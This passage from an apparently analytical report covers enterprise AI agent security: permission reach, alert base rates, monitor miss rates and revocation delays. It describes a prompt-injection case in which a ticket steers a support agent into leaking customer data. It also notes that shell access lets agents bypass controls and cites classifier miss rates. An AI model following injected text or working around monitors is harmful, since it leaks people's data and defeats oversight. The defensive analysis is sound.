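Agents complicate the graph because the person who starts one may not be the person whose access it uses. Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, explains how this happens in Microsoft's products. BloodHound, made by the security company SpecterOps, searches a graph of identities for routes that an attacker could take. In Copilot Studio, an agent's maker can let it connect to a file store with the maker's own credentials. A junior employee who is allowed to use the agent can then get data out of the store without permission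 to open it. Each setting looks reasonable separately, because the employee is allowed to use the agent, the maker chose the connection on purpose, and the maker needs the data for their own work.

If an agent that uses its maker's credentials is also open to anyone with the link, a stranger gets the same access through it. Shamir notes that different teams may review these two settings on different administration pages, so neither sees the combination. Employees who can edit the agent's instructions have even more influence, because they can change what it does with its maker's credentials. A flow, a sequence of automated steps that an agent can start, may change the identity again, and so may any flow that it starts. By the end, the original user's identity may play no part in deciding whether to allow a request.

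A governance professional in healthcare described the same problem to Elsayed and Jones. If a colleague with access to patients' health records builds an agent and shares it, everyone who uses the agent gains access to those records through it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the example of a chief financial officer's agent that answers questions in a group chat. The agent has access to salaries because the officer does, and it may reveal them to people in the chat who don't. To be safe, the agent would need to be limited to data that everyone in the chat can access, but there is no standard way to compute that limit.

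One partial remedy is to give each agent fewer permissions than its user has. *Context Kubernetes* (Mouzouni, 2026) enforces this by refusing to register an agent whose permissions equal or exceed its user's. The rule would have stopped the payroll agent from using the sales team's key if someone had registered the agent. It doesn't fix the group chat, where the agent stays within the officer's permissions and the problem is who reads the answer. When agents pass work to other agents, each step raises the question of whose authority applies, and *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) concludes that no widely deployed system resolves it completely.

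A company might therefore report both the number of agents that can reach sensitive data and the number of people who can reach it only through an agent. At the invented company, 1,300 agents can reach sensitive data. A single popular agent could give hundreds of people access they would not otherwise have.

### Where the search fails

The search finds only labelled data. If the HR department keeps medical notes in an unlabelled folder, the search doesn't count an agent for being able to read them. Copying is a common cause of missing labels. For example, the payroll agent's merged spreadsheet may sit in an ordinary folder without the label that the originals had. If labelling is incomplete, the count of 1,300 is a lower bound.

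The size of the error depends on how many sensitive stores each agent can reach, because the search needs only one labelled store to count an agent. If labels cover a share c of the sensitive stores, and an agent can reach k of them, then:

chance that the search counts the agent = 1 − (1 − c)^k

Suppose labels cover 60% of the invented company's sensitive stores. An agent that can reach one such store has a 60% chance of being counted, and an agent that can reach three has a 94% chance. If half the agents are of each kind, the search counts about 77% of them, and the real number is 1,300 ÷ 0.77, or about 1,700. This estimate is valid only if the missing labels are spread at random. In practice, a whole department may have labelled nothing, and the search would then miss every agent that works only there.

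Labels can also be too broad. If a company marks every document confidential, it will find that nearly all its agents can reach sensitive data. That result is accurate by the company's own definition, but it doesn't help the company decide which agents to check.

Shared accounts cause a different error. The graph shows that the sales team's key opens the customer database, but not which programs hold a copy of the key. The analyst's agent appears in the search only if the company knows that someone pasted the key into it. Shared accounts also spoil the measure of used access, because the database's log shows that the sales team's account read some records, but not whether an agent or a salesperson was responsible.

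Permissions in outside software are often invisible from inside the company. A sales platform or payroll provider has its own users, roles and sharing settings, which a search of the company's sign-in system does not cover. AWS has the same limitation with other companies' accounts. It can report that an outside account has access to a data store, but not which people or programs in that account could use that access.

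Tools for searching also have limits. The internal access check that AWS (2025) introduced covered three of its storage and database services at launch, and it doesn't work for organisations with more than 70,000 users and roles. A company with 150,000 agents, as in Gartner's forecast, would exceed that limit if half of them had their own identities.

Tools differ in how they treat access that is uncertain. AWS's check for external access reports any access it can't rule out, because AWS prefers false alarms to missed access, so it tends to overcount. Shamir's product tends to undercount because it leaves out relationships it can't confirm, such as some shared connections and several kinds of access in Microsoft's platform for building agents. A company that switches tools can therefore expect its count to change even if permissions stay the same.

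### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

An agent that can only read payroll records is less dangerous than one that can also change bank details. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) uses three terms to distinguish such cases. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm still possible with security controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can cause before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

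OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. Its reachable surface is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to someone outside the company. If a person must approve each message, the agent can't send one alone, so its maximum completed effect is smaller. Its effective blast radius also shrinks, but not to zero, because the agent has already read the records and the approval step covers only one way out. If the agent could also open web pages, it could put a customer's details into the address of a page that an attacker controls, and there would be no message to approve. OpenAI therefore recommends limiting both what the agent can read and what it can send.

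Other authors use "blast radius" differently, so readers need to check the definition before comparing two figures. In some of the work covered by the survey *SoK* (2025), it means every resource that an identity can reach in a permission graph, which is close to OpenAI's reachable surface. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* defines it as whatever one mistake or compromise can affect before a new authorisation decision, which is closer to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. The book's example is a database incident in which one identity could reach both the main data and the recovery copies. The distinction existed only in the operator's mind, so a single failure could affect both.

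The invented company's count of 1,300 agents measures part of the reachable surface. Requiring approval for outgoing messages would make some of those agents much safer without changing the count. To measure the blast radius, the company would have to test its controls, for example by planting a harmful instruction in a document and checking whether anything stops the agent from carrying it out.

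### Agents that could leak what they read

Of the 1,300 agents with access to sensitive data, 65 (5%) can also read content from outside the company and send data out. These 65 are 1% of all known agents and should come first in any review.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a dangerous combination of abilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The combination is dangerous because an AI model can mistake text it reads for instructions. Borah's support agent has all three abilities. An attacker submits a customer ticket that tells the agent to look up another customer's account and include the details in its reply. The agent's token allows the lookup, and the reply gives the attacker the details without any need to steal a password or break into anything.

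For the other 1,235 agents, an attacker would need another step, such as stealing a credential or getting instructions to the agent through someone inside the company. Those agents can still do damage by mistake. But any stranger who can send an email or fill in a form might cause one of the 65 to disclose sensitive data, and a disclosure is hard to undo.

Reviewing tools one at a time will miss most of these combinations. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined servers that provide tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. It found 121 with a tool that takes in outside content, 149 with a tool that reaches private data and 89 with a tool that can send data out over the network. Only 2 servers had all three kinds. An agent that connects to three servers, one of each kind, has all three abilities, even though each server would pass a check for the combination.

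The company has to check each agent to count those that can both read outside content and send data out, because separate totals don't show the overlap. If 30% of the 1,300 agents can read outside content and 10% can send data out, anywhere from 0 to 130 agents could do both. Agents that handle email can do both, so the overlap is probably larger than chance would produce.

The check is also easy to get wrong for agents that run commands. OpenAI warns that an agent with a command shell and unrestricted network access can get around higher-level controls. For example, a coding agent without an email tool can still send a file out with one command. The figure of 65 is right only if the company restricts the network connections of its other command-running agents. Otherwise, the count should also include every one of them that can reach sensitive data and reads web pages or outside code.

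Agents can also have all three abilities between them. One agent reads payroll and writes a summary, and another reads the summary and emails it to an outside accountant. Neither has all three abilities alone, so neither is among the 65 unless the search includes arrows from agent to agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) calculates a blast radius for each agent, first from its own actions and then with its influence on other agents included. In its worked example, one agent's radius rises from about 0.05 to 0.22.

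At an hour per agent, one person could review the group of 65 agents in less than two weeks, while 1,300 would take about 33 weeks. Removing any one of the three abilities closes the path, so the reviewer can remove the one the task needs least. Borah's support agent has to read tickets and send replies, but it doesn't need the whole customer table. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* automates this with a layer of rules that blocks dangerous combinations of permissions, even when each permission is legitimate.

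### What people type into AI tools

Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption & Risk Report* (2026) found that 39.7% of interactions with AI tools involve sensitive data. This frequently quoted figure measures how often AI use involves sensitive data, not which agents can reach it. Cyberhaven, which sells data-security software, drew on billions of data movements by hundreds of thousands of employees at 222 companies during 2025. Interactions include prompts and copy-paste actions, and data counts as sensitive if the customer's own rules mark it so. Cyberhaven excluded customers that mark everything as sensitive.

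The 39.7% figure is a share of interactions, not of employees, tools or agents. It is closest to used access, but it mostly covers people putting data into tools. If the payroll analyst pasted a salary table into a chatbot, that would count as one sensitive interaction. If their agent fetched the same table by itself every Monday, the interaction might not count, because nobody would have typed or pasted anything. A company whose staff are careful about pasting could have a low percentage and still have 1,300 agents with access to its sensitive data.

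Cyberhaven also reports that the average employee enters sensitive data once every three days. Combining the two figures gives about 0.8 interactions per employee per day, averaged across a workforce where only about a third use such tools regularly. By comparison, one of the invented company's agents takes 200 actions a day.

Cyberhaven's *AI Agent Sprawl* (2026) nevertheless cites the figure to show why unlisted agents threaten data security. The figure supports the claim that sensitive data often ends up in AI tools, but it provides no evidence about how many agents can reach such data or how often they do.

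A percentage can also stay the same while the volume grows. Cyberhaven's *2026 AI Adoption and Risk Report* (2026), a six-month update published in July, reported that movements of data into and out of AI web applications rose by 80% in a year, from 21.2 million in June 2025 to 38.1 million in June 2026. It didn't update the 39.7% share for sensitive data, but if that share had held steady, the number of sensitive movements would also have risen by 80%. The update recommends that companies also track which agents run on their devices, how often, and with what level of system access.

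### Weighting by number and kind of records

In the count of 1,300, an agent that can look up one customer's phone number counts the same as an agent that can download every patient's medical history. To distinguish them, the company could estimate how many records of each kind an agent can reach, multiply each number by a weight for how harmful disclosure would be, and add up the results. This weighted total would fall if the company narrowed the support agent's token from the whole customer table to one record at a time, but the count would stay at 1,300 because the agent could still reach sensitive data.

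Weights can also serve as limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a weight between 0 and 1 when the organisation deploys it, and gives each agent a ceiling. Every action uses up part of the ceiling:

resources an agent may still touch = resources in its scope with a weight no greater than (ceiling − amount already used)

An agent with a ceiling of 0.8 that has used 0.5 can still access a shared calendar with a weight of 0.1, but not a payroll store with a weight of 0.6. A sub-agent's scope and remaining allowance can't exceed those of the agent that created it, so delegating work doesn't increase the possible damage.

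Somebody has to choose the weights, and the choice can decide which agent ranks as more serious. Suppose one agent at the invented company can reach 5,000 payroll records and another can reach 200,000 customer contact records. If a payroll record counts as 10 contact records, the payroll agent scores 50,000, a quarter of the other agent's score. If it counts as 50, the payroll agent scores 250,000 and ranks higher. The order changes at a weight of 40, and the company cannot determine by measurement whether the correct weight is above or below that. *Bounded Agents* derives its weights from the organisation's existing risk documents, which makes them consistent, but they still depend on the judgement of whoever wrote those documents.

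Some sensitive data is hard to count in records. A source-code repository might be one record or a million lines, and a single administrator's password may matter more than any table because of the systems it gives access to. Harm also doesn't rise in proportion to the number of records. Losing 200,000 records is worse than losing 100,000, but probably not twice as bad for the company's reputation.

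If one agent can reach at least as many records of every kind as another, it ranks at least as high whatever the weights are. For other pairs of agents, the company can try a range of weights and see which agents stay near the top. It could also publish, next to each agent's score, the number of records of each kind it can reach, so that readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

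## Alert frequency and what drives it

Companies usually learn that an agent has done something wrong through alerts, which monitoring software raises when an action looks harmful or breaks a rule. A company with 400 alerts a day doesn't necessarily have worse agents than one with 40, because it may have more agents or watch them more closely.

### From an action to an alert

Suppose the payroll analyst's agent emails its merged spreadsheet to an outside accountant. Some system has to log the email before anyone can receive a warning. OpenAI recommends that each record include who started the work, which agent acted and on what task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and what changed. One system rarely holds all these details. An access gateway can record what the agent attempted and with whose authority, security software on the laptop can record the state of the machine, and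 the agent's own program can often supply the purpose. The mail system would record only that the analyst sent an attachment, because the agent uses the analyst's login.

A rule or a model then scores the action. A rule might flag every email that carries a payroll file to an outside address. A model might score each action from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks given that agent's task. If the threshold is 0.8, an email that scores 0.85 raises an alert, and one that scores 0.75 is only logged. The alert joins a queue, and someone on the security team may or may not look at it.

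A harmful action can be missed at any of these steps. *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps* (Underhill, 2026) describes more than 338 million simulated attacks that the company Picus ran on its customers' systems between January and June 2026. The systems logged 58% of the attacks and raised an alert for 14%, so about three quarters of the logged attacks produced no warning. Picus attributed 49% of detection rule failures to performance problems and 41% to log collection. The tests simulated general attacks rather than misbehaving agents. The defences also blocked many of the attacks, so some teams may have seen no need for an alert.

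Alert counts can also mix blocked actions with completed ones. If a gateway stops the payroll email, the alert may look the same as if the accountant had received it. OpenAI recommends keeping enough evidence to tell a blocked attempt from one that took effect. A company that counts the two separately will know how many of its alerts involved harm.

### What the raw number depends on

The raw number depends on how many agents there are, how active they are, how many of them the monitoring covers, where the threshold is, and how often agents misbehave:

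alerts per day = agents × actions per agent × share of agents watched × share of actions flagged

The threshold and the rate of misbehaviour both affect the last term:

share flagged = (share harmful × share of harmful actions caught) + (share harmless × share of harmless actions wrongly flagged)

Suppose the invented company monitors all 6,500 of its known agents, which together take 1.3 million actions a day, and 1 in 100,000 of those actions is harmful. The detector catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

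| | Actions a day | Alerts a day |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 13 | 12 |
| Harmless | 1,299,987 | 1,300 |
| Total | 1,300,000 | 1,312 |

Only 12 of the 1,312 alerts, fewer than 1 in 100, are real. Even a detector that handles 99.9% of harmless actions correctly produces mostly false alerts, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 100,000 to 1.

This argument comes from Axelsson (1999), *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, a paper about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. The base rate is how common something is before any test, and the fallacy is to ignore it when interpreting a result. In Axelsson's example, a medical test is 99% accurate for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

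Axelsson's example was a site with a few dozen workstations, a million log records a day and two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, about 2% of alarms would be real even if the detector caught every intrusion. For two thirds of alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to 1 in 100,000. Axelsson doubted that any detector could do this and still catch at least half of the intrusions.

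At the invented company, catching all 13 harmful actions would raise the share of alerts that are real only from 0.9% to 1.0%. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.001% would instead raise it to 47%. The table below shows how each of the five factors affects the daily number of alerts.

| Change | Alerts a day |
|---|---|
| None | 1,312 |
| Twice as many agents | 2,623 |
| Each agent twice as active | 2,623 |
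| Monitoring covers only half the agents | 656 |
| Higher threshold (catches 70%, wrongly flags 0.05%) | 659 |
| Harmful actions twice as common | 1,323 |

If harmful actions became twice as common, the company would see about 12 more alerts a day, an increase of less than 1%. Chance alone would move the count by about 36 from one day to the next, so the increase would be hard to notice in the daily total.

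### Choosing a threshold

Axelsson notes that a detector's false alarm rate and its rate of missed intrusions are linked, since it could catch every intrusion by flagging everything or avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives both rates for a classifier that checks the actions of coding agents. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents, a fast first filter wrongly flagged 8.5%. Adding a slower second check reduced this to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

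At those rates, the invented company would have about 110,000 wrong flags a day with the first filter alone and 5,200 with both checks. The first filter alone would catch 12 of the 13 daily harmful actions, and both checks together would catch 11. Missing one more harmful action a day to avoid 105,000 wrong flags seems reasonable, although it depends on how bad the missed action could be. Anthropic's classifier blocks actions without asking a person, and the agent usually finds another way to proceed, so a wrong flag does little harm. If someone had to read every flag, even 5,200 a day would be too many.

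### Four better measures

**Alerts per 1,000 actions** adjusts for the number of agents and how busy they are. The invented company has 1,312 alerts for 1.3 million actions, or about 1 per 1,000. The denominator should include only actions that the monitoring recorded. But if half the agents stopped sending logs, alerts and recorded actions would both halve and the rate would stay at 1, so the company should also track recorded actions per known agent, which would fall from 200 to 100.

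**The share confirmed as real** is the number of alerts reviewers judged real divided by the number they reviewed. Suppose the company has five reviewers who each spend ten minutes on an alert. In an eight-hour day they review 240 of the 1,312 alerts, and if they choose them at random they find about 2 real ones, or 0.9%. Dividing by all 1,312 would give 0.2%, which wrongly treats every unread alert as false. Reviewers also need an agreed definition of a real alert, since one may count a blocked attempt as real and another may dismiss it.

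**The share reviewed in time** is the share of alerts that someone examines within a preset limit, such as four hours. If the five reviewers finish their 240 alerts within the limit, the share is 18%. Reviewing all 1,312 would take about 27 people. If the company has 8,000 agents, as its capture-recapture estimate suggests, they take about 16 harmful actions a day. The monitoring records 13 of these and raises alerts for 12, but a person looks at only 2.

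Backlogs like this are common, though estimates of their size differ. Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026) describes a Prophet Security survey in which security teams never investigated 28% of alerts, and about 60% of respondents said that an alert they had missed or never investigated turned out to matter. ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC* cites a Dropzone AI survey in which 55% of alerts were not investigated or validated, and only 2% of organisations fully investigated every alert. Both companies sell AI tools for investigating alerts, so they benefit from high figures.

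**Repeat alerts per agent** is the number of alerts divided by the number of agents that raised at least one. If 400 agents raised the invented company's 1,312 alerts, the mean would be 3.3. The mean can hide a few extreme cases, as it can for agents per laptop. An agent that copies the same files every night may trigger the same rule each time, and if ten such agents account for 650 alerts, correcting ten settings would roughly halve the daily total. False alerts are often easier to reduce than the base-rate calculation suggests, because they tend to come from the same harmless routines.

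Repeats can also come from an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. Anthropic's Claude Code goes back to asking its user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. The invented company could similarly group repeats into one case for review and move the case up the queue as it grows. Silencing alerts from an agent that has raised 50 false ones would be riskier, because the next one might be real.

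### When the number of alerts falls

Suppose the invented company's alerts fall from 1,312 a day to about 656. Its agents may be safer, for example because teams removed tools the agents didn't need and fewer actions now look suspicious. Or someone may have raised the alert threshold, or a faulty software update may have stopped half the agents from sending logs. Fewer harmful actions can't explain the fall on their own, because only 12 of the original 1,312 daily alerts were real.

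In Prophet Security's survey, up to 40% of organisations had switched off detection rules because they lacked the capacity to deal with the alerts. Help Net Security considers it sound practice to remove a rule that has never led to anything, but a loss of coverage to remove one because nobody read its alerts. The alert count falls in both cases.

A planted test event, which is a harmless imitation of a harmful action, can help separate these explanations. For example, the company could have an agent try to email a fake payroll file to an outside address that the company controls, then check whether an alert follows. The company can't work out from real alerts what share of harmful actions the detector catches, because it doesn't know how many the detector missed. It does know how many events it planted, so it can calculate the share of those that the detector caught.

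The last two columns show what the company would expect to find if it planted 100 events a month, spread at random across its known agents.

| Situation | Alerts a day | Planted events in the logs | Planted events that raised an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 1,312 | 100 | 90 |
| Agents are safer | 656 | 100 | 90 |
| Someone raised the threshold | 659 | 100 | 70 |
| Half the agents stopped sending logs | 656 | 50 | 45 |

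If the results for planted events haven't changed, the drop in alerts comes from the agents, although there may simply be fewer of them or they may be less active. The company can check this by counting its known agents and the actions recorded for each. If planted events reach the logs but raise fewer alerts, someone has probably changed the threshold or a rule. If they don't reach the logs, the monitoring has a gap.

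The test needs enough planted events to show a difference. A detector that still catches 90% of events would catch seven or fewer out of ten about 7% of the time, so a small test could easily mislead. With 100 events, it would almost never catch 70 or fewer. The events also need to cover all kinds of agents and laptops, because planting them only on a well-kept test machine would not expose missing logs elsewhere. They need hidden labels so that the company can leave them out of its ordinary alert counts without the reviewers recognising them.

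Planted events can also test people. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks with an agent that asked for approval before acting. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while Anthropic's classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

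The decline fits Axelsson's expectation that a security officer who mostly sees false alarms will soon learn to ignore all alarms. It is weaker evidence about security teams, because the testers were approving requests on someone else's project and had nothing of their own at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it published when it made the classifier the default. A company could run a similar test on its own reviewers by planting a few alerts in their queue.

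Planted events measure only how well a detector catches the kinds of harm the testers imagined. Anthropic's two-stage check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, but 17% of the 52 dangerous actions its agents attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. Blatant test events would not reveal that weakness, so a company should base some test events on its own past incidents.

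### Published alert rates

The 2026 edition of Netskope's Cloud and Threat Report gives an average of 223 AI-related data policy violations per organisation per month. Netskope sells software that inspects web and cloud traffic, and the figure comes from its customers' traffic between October 2024 and October 2025. A violation occurs when a user sends sensitive data to an AI application against the organisation's rules, so the figure mostly measures what people do with chatbots and similar tools and isn't a rate of agent misbehaviour.

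The typical organisation sent 18,000 prompts a month and had about 12 violations per 1,000 prompts, committed by about 3% of its AI users. The top quarter of organisations averaged 2,100 violations a month, committed by 13% of AI users. Netskope also found that violations had doubled in a year while prompts had risen sixfold, from 3,000 a month. This implies that the violation rate fell by two thirds, from about 37 per 1,000 prompts.

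Netskope doesn't treat this as good news, because the count includes only violations its software detected. Half of the organisations had no enforceable data protection policy for AI applications, so their staff could send sensitive data unnoticed. An organisation that introduces such a policy will probably record more violations, even if its staff become more careful.

A later report, Netskope (2026), covers a subset of customers from June 2025 to July 2026 and separates two directions. Upstream violations occur when a user or agent sends data to an AI service against the rules. Downstream violations occur when the service returns data that the user or agent isn't allowed to see. Dividing the weekly averages by weekly prompts gives these rates:

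| | A year earlier | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per week | 1,498 | 4,731 |
| Upstream violations per week | 44 | 69 |
| Upstream violations per 1,000 prompts | 29 | 15 |
| Downstream violations per week | 12 | 31 |
| Downstream violations per 1,000 prompts | 8.0 | 6.6 |

Both counts rose and both rates fell. But prompts may be a poor denominator for downstream violations, which Netskope links to agents' use of the Model Context Protocol. That use grew much faster than prompts did, with transactions rising by 375% in ten weeks. The number of requests that agents make to company data would be a better denominator, but Netskope's weekly averages don't include it.

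IDM's *Downstream AI Data Violations More Than Double* reports that 87.52% of all alerts in the same data were upstream violations and 9.24% were downstream, a ratio of more than 9 to 1. This is much higher than the ratio of about 2 to 1 in the weekly averages, probably because a few organisations with very large numbers of upstream violations dominate the pooled total. The pooled total also doesn't reflect severity, since malicious code in an AI service's reply is the rarest type of alert that Netskope lists but among the most serious.

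Another widely quoted figure is a 685% rise in AI-related security alerts between February and June 2026. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026) reports this rise and says that 94.1% of the alerts were noise and 5.8% were genuine risks. Capstone Technologies Group's *Enterprise AI Adoption Reshapes SOC Detection for Claude, Codex and Cursor* attributes the noise figure to the security vendor Intezer, and notes that coding agents' behaviour resembles attackers' techniques. A detection rule written before such agents were common can flag an agent as an intruder when it searches folders and runs commands.

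The 685% is growth in a raw count, so wider use of agents could account for much of it. Netskope found that the share of organisations using Claude Code rose from under 1% to 75% in a year. The 5.8% is more informative, at about six times the invented company's 0.9%. With the same detector, the invented company would need about 7 harmful actions per 100,000, instead of 1, for 5.8% of its alerts to be real. A detector that wrongly flagged about a seventh as many harmless actions could equally produce that share.

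Few companies publish rates for their own agents. Anthropic's figure of 0.4% of actions wrongly flagged is 4 per 1,000, four times the rate assumed for the invented company. The payroll company Gusto reports through Anthropic that about 10% of its Claude Code sessions since mid-May 2026 included at least one block. The two figures may describe similar behaviour, because if the classifier blocked 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, a session with 26 actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block.

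In May and June 2026, Anthropic also had a model grade customer sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions in which people approved actions by hand, and 2.4% of those that used the classifier. The rates across all sessions are probably far lower, because these figures cover only flagged ones.

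## Timing the removal of an agent's permissions

When an alert about an agent turns out to be real, or the agent is no longer needed, someone has to revoke its access. The agent keeps that access for a while after the decision to revoke it, and the delay depends on the credentials it holds, how many systems accept them and how quickly people act. Published figures usually cover only part of this delay.

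### The steps in a removal

Suppose an alert at the invented company concerns the payroll analyst's agent, which has emailed its merged spreadsheet to the wrong outside address. The agent uses tokens in the analyst's name for email and payroll, and the sales team's shared key for the customer database. Its removal might go like this:

| Time | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Trigger | Monitoring software raises the alert |
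| 09:40 | Decision | A reviewer decides that the agent must lose all its access and orders IT to halt it |
| 09:55 | Change entered | An administrator withdraws the approval that lets the agent act as the analyst |
| 09:57 | Change received | The email system refuses the agent |
| 10:20 | Running work ended | A technician closes the agent's program on the laptop |
| 10:50 | Change received | The agent's payroll token expires, and the payroll database refuses it |
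| 14:05 | Change entered and received | The sales team has moved to a new key, and an administrator disables the old one |
| 15:00 | Result checked | A tester tries each of the agent's old credentials, and every system refuses them |

The answer to "how long did it take?" depends on which two steps the company chooses.

| Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First change entered | First system refuses | 2 minutes |
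| Decision | First change entered | 15 minutes |
| First change entered | Payroll database refuses | 55 minutes |
| Decision | Last system refuses | 4 hours 25 minutes |
| Trigger | Last system refuses | 5 hours 5 minutes |
| Trigger | Result checked | 6 hours |

Time to revoke is the 4 hours 25 minutes in the fourth row. Time to stop is the 40 minutes from the order at 09:40 until the technician closes the program.

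AWS's *Metrics for secure access and delegation* defines "time to revoke access" as the average time between identifying that access needs to end and revoking it. The definition doesn't specify whether access counts as revoked when an administrator enters the change or when every system has applied it. The time to revoke in the example could therefore be 15 minutes or 4 hours 25 minutes. The shorter figure is easier to collect because a ticketing system records when an administrator closes a request, while the last system's refusal of the agent's access may appear only in one database's logs.

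AWS suggests improving time to revoke with automation and regular permission audits. Automation would mostly shorten the step between the decision and the change, and would not make the payroll token expire sooner. Audits shorten the time before the decision, which the metric leaves out. If the analyst changed departments in March and an audit found the agent in September, a removal completed an hour later would count as one hour, although the agent had unneeded access for six months.

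Unread alerts cause a similar gap. The invented company's reviewers examine only 18% of alerts, so most never lead to a decision and their revocation time is never measured. The company could separately report the time from trigger to decision and the number of triggers still awaiting a decision.

### Why a change is not instant

Self-contained tokens account for much of the delay in removing an agent's access. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the security firm ERNW, explains how they work in Entra ID, Microsoft's sign-in service. The service writes the permissions and expiry time into the token and signs it. A system that receives the token checks the signature and contents without contacting the sign-in service, so it can accept the token even after an administrator has disabled the account. Cancelling a user's sessions in Entra ID normally affects only the tokens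 used for renewal, so an access token that the agent already holds can keep working for up to 90 minutes.

If a token lasts 60 minutes and the removal comes at a random moment, the token has 30 minutes left on average. But an agent often holds a separate token for each system, and the removal is complete only when the last one expires. For n tokens issued at independent times:

average wait for the last token = lifetime × n ÷ (n + 1)

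With three one-hour tokens the average wait is 45 minutes, and with nine it is 54 minutes.

Shorter token lifetimes would reduce the wait but require more renewals. If all 6,500 agents at the invented company ran continuously with three tokens each, they would make 19,500 renewals an hour with one-hour tokens and 234,000 with five-minute tokens. A network fault during any renewal could interrupt the agent's work. Microsoft tried shorter lifetimes and found that they made its services less reliable and worse to use without eliminating the risk.

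Some systems instead use tokens with no readable contents, so they must ask the issuer what each token allows, and a cancelled token fails at the next check. The OAuth standard defines a way to ask, but Entra ID doesn't offer it. According to ERNW, Microsoft's reason is that an extra message for every request would be too expensive at its scale. The load would be much smaller for one company. If each action involves one request, the invented company's 1.3 million actions a day come to about 15 checks a second.

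OAuth defines a way to cancel a token, but it notifies only the issuer. This has no effect on a self-contained token, because systems accept those without checking with the issuer. A proposal for a list of cancelled tokens that systems could check expired before it became a standard.

Refresh tokens let a program obtain a new access token when the old one expires. According to Microsoft Tech Community, a refresh token lasts 14 days or more and an access token lasts 60 to 90 minutes. If an administrator cancels only the access token, the agent can use its refresh token to get another. If the administrator cancels only the refresh token, the agent keeps its access until the current access token expires. Similarly, Microsoft describes disabling an agent's own identity as a way to prevent the agent from receiving tokens, which would not by itself cancel a self-contained token the agent already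 has.

**Static keys** may have no expiry date, so they work until someone disables them. Disabling a key can be quick, but a shared key takes longer because everyone else who uses it needs a replacement first. This is why the sales team's key was disabled last in the example. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket recommends one key per agent, which an administrator can disable on the provider's platform. If an agent uses five outside services, the administrator may have to disable five keys.

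The company also has to know which services those are. Guy Bourgault of the technology services company Concentrix recommends reviewing an agent's last 60 days of activity before retiring it. An agent that prepares tax figures every quarter might not run in that time, so the review should cover at least one full cycle of the agent's work. Connections between cloud providers are also easy to overlook. Will Pocknell of Insight, an IT services company, gives the example of a setting that makes Google's cloud trust tokens from Entra. A company retiring the agent should remove that setting too.

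A credential manager can reduce this work by supplying access on demand, so that the agent never holds a key. Disabling the agent in the manager then stops it from gaining new access to any system that uses the manager. OpenAI warns that responders must still account for tokens the agent has already obtained.

**Cached decisions** are answers that a system stores so that it needn't repeat a check. If the email system keeps each answer for five minutes, an agent that passed a check at 09:54 may continue until 09:59, even though an administrator removed its access at 09:55. Storing answers for longer reduces traffic but lengthens the possible delay by the same amount.

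Permissions granted through **group membership** require more copying. When a manager removes the payroll analyst from the finance group, the change has to reach every system that relies on the membership list, and it may also have to pass through any larger group that contains the finance group. A self-contained token may still hold permissions based on the old membership.

**Tokens handed to sub-agents** can outlast the token of the agent that started the work. Suppose the payroll agent's token expires at 10:50, and at 10:45 the agent gives a task to a sub-agent, which receives its own one-hour token. If the service issuing that token doesn't check whether the payroll agent has lost its access, the sub-agent can continue until 11:45. Another level of sub-agents could add almost another hour. OpenAI recommends that suspending an agent stop new credentials from being issued, end the agent's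 tasks and sessions, and send revocation signals to other systems. It also advises responders to check that delegated work is contained.

### Standards for pushing revocation signals

Systems can end access before a token expires if the sign-in service can notify them of a change. OpenID's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for exchanging security events between systems. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) applies this to access that a system has already granted. Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has been generally available since January 2022.

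In Microsoft's version, when an administrator cancels a user's sessions, Entra ID sends an event to services such as Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. If the user's program then presents a token that hasn't expired, Exchange finds the cancellation, refuses the request and replies that a new token is needed. The program has to be able to process this reply and return to Entra ID, which re-evaluates the user and can require a new sign-in.

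The events cover deleted or disabled accounts, changed passwords, newly required multifactor authentication, cancelled sessions and a high risk score, but not leaving a group. The payroll analyst's move to another department might therefore trigger no signal. ERNW did not test whether a group change takes effect before an existing token expires.

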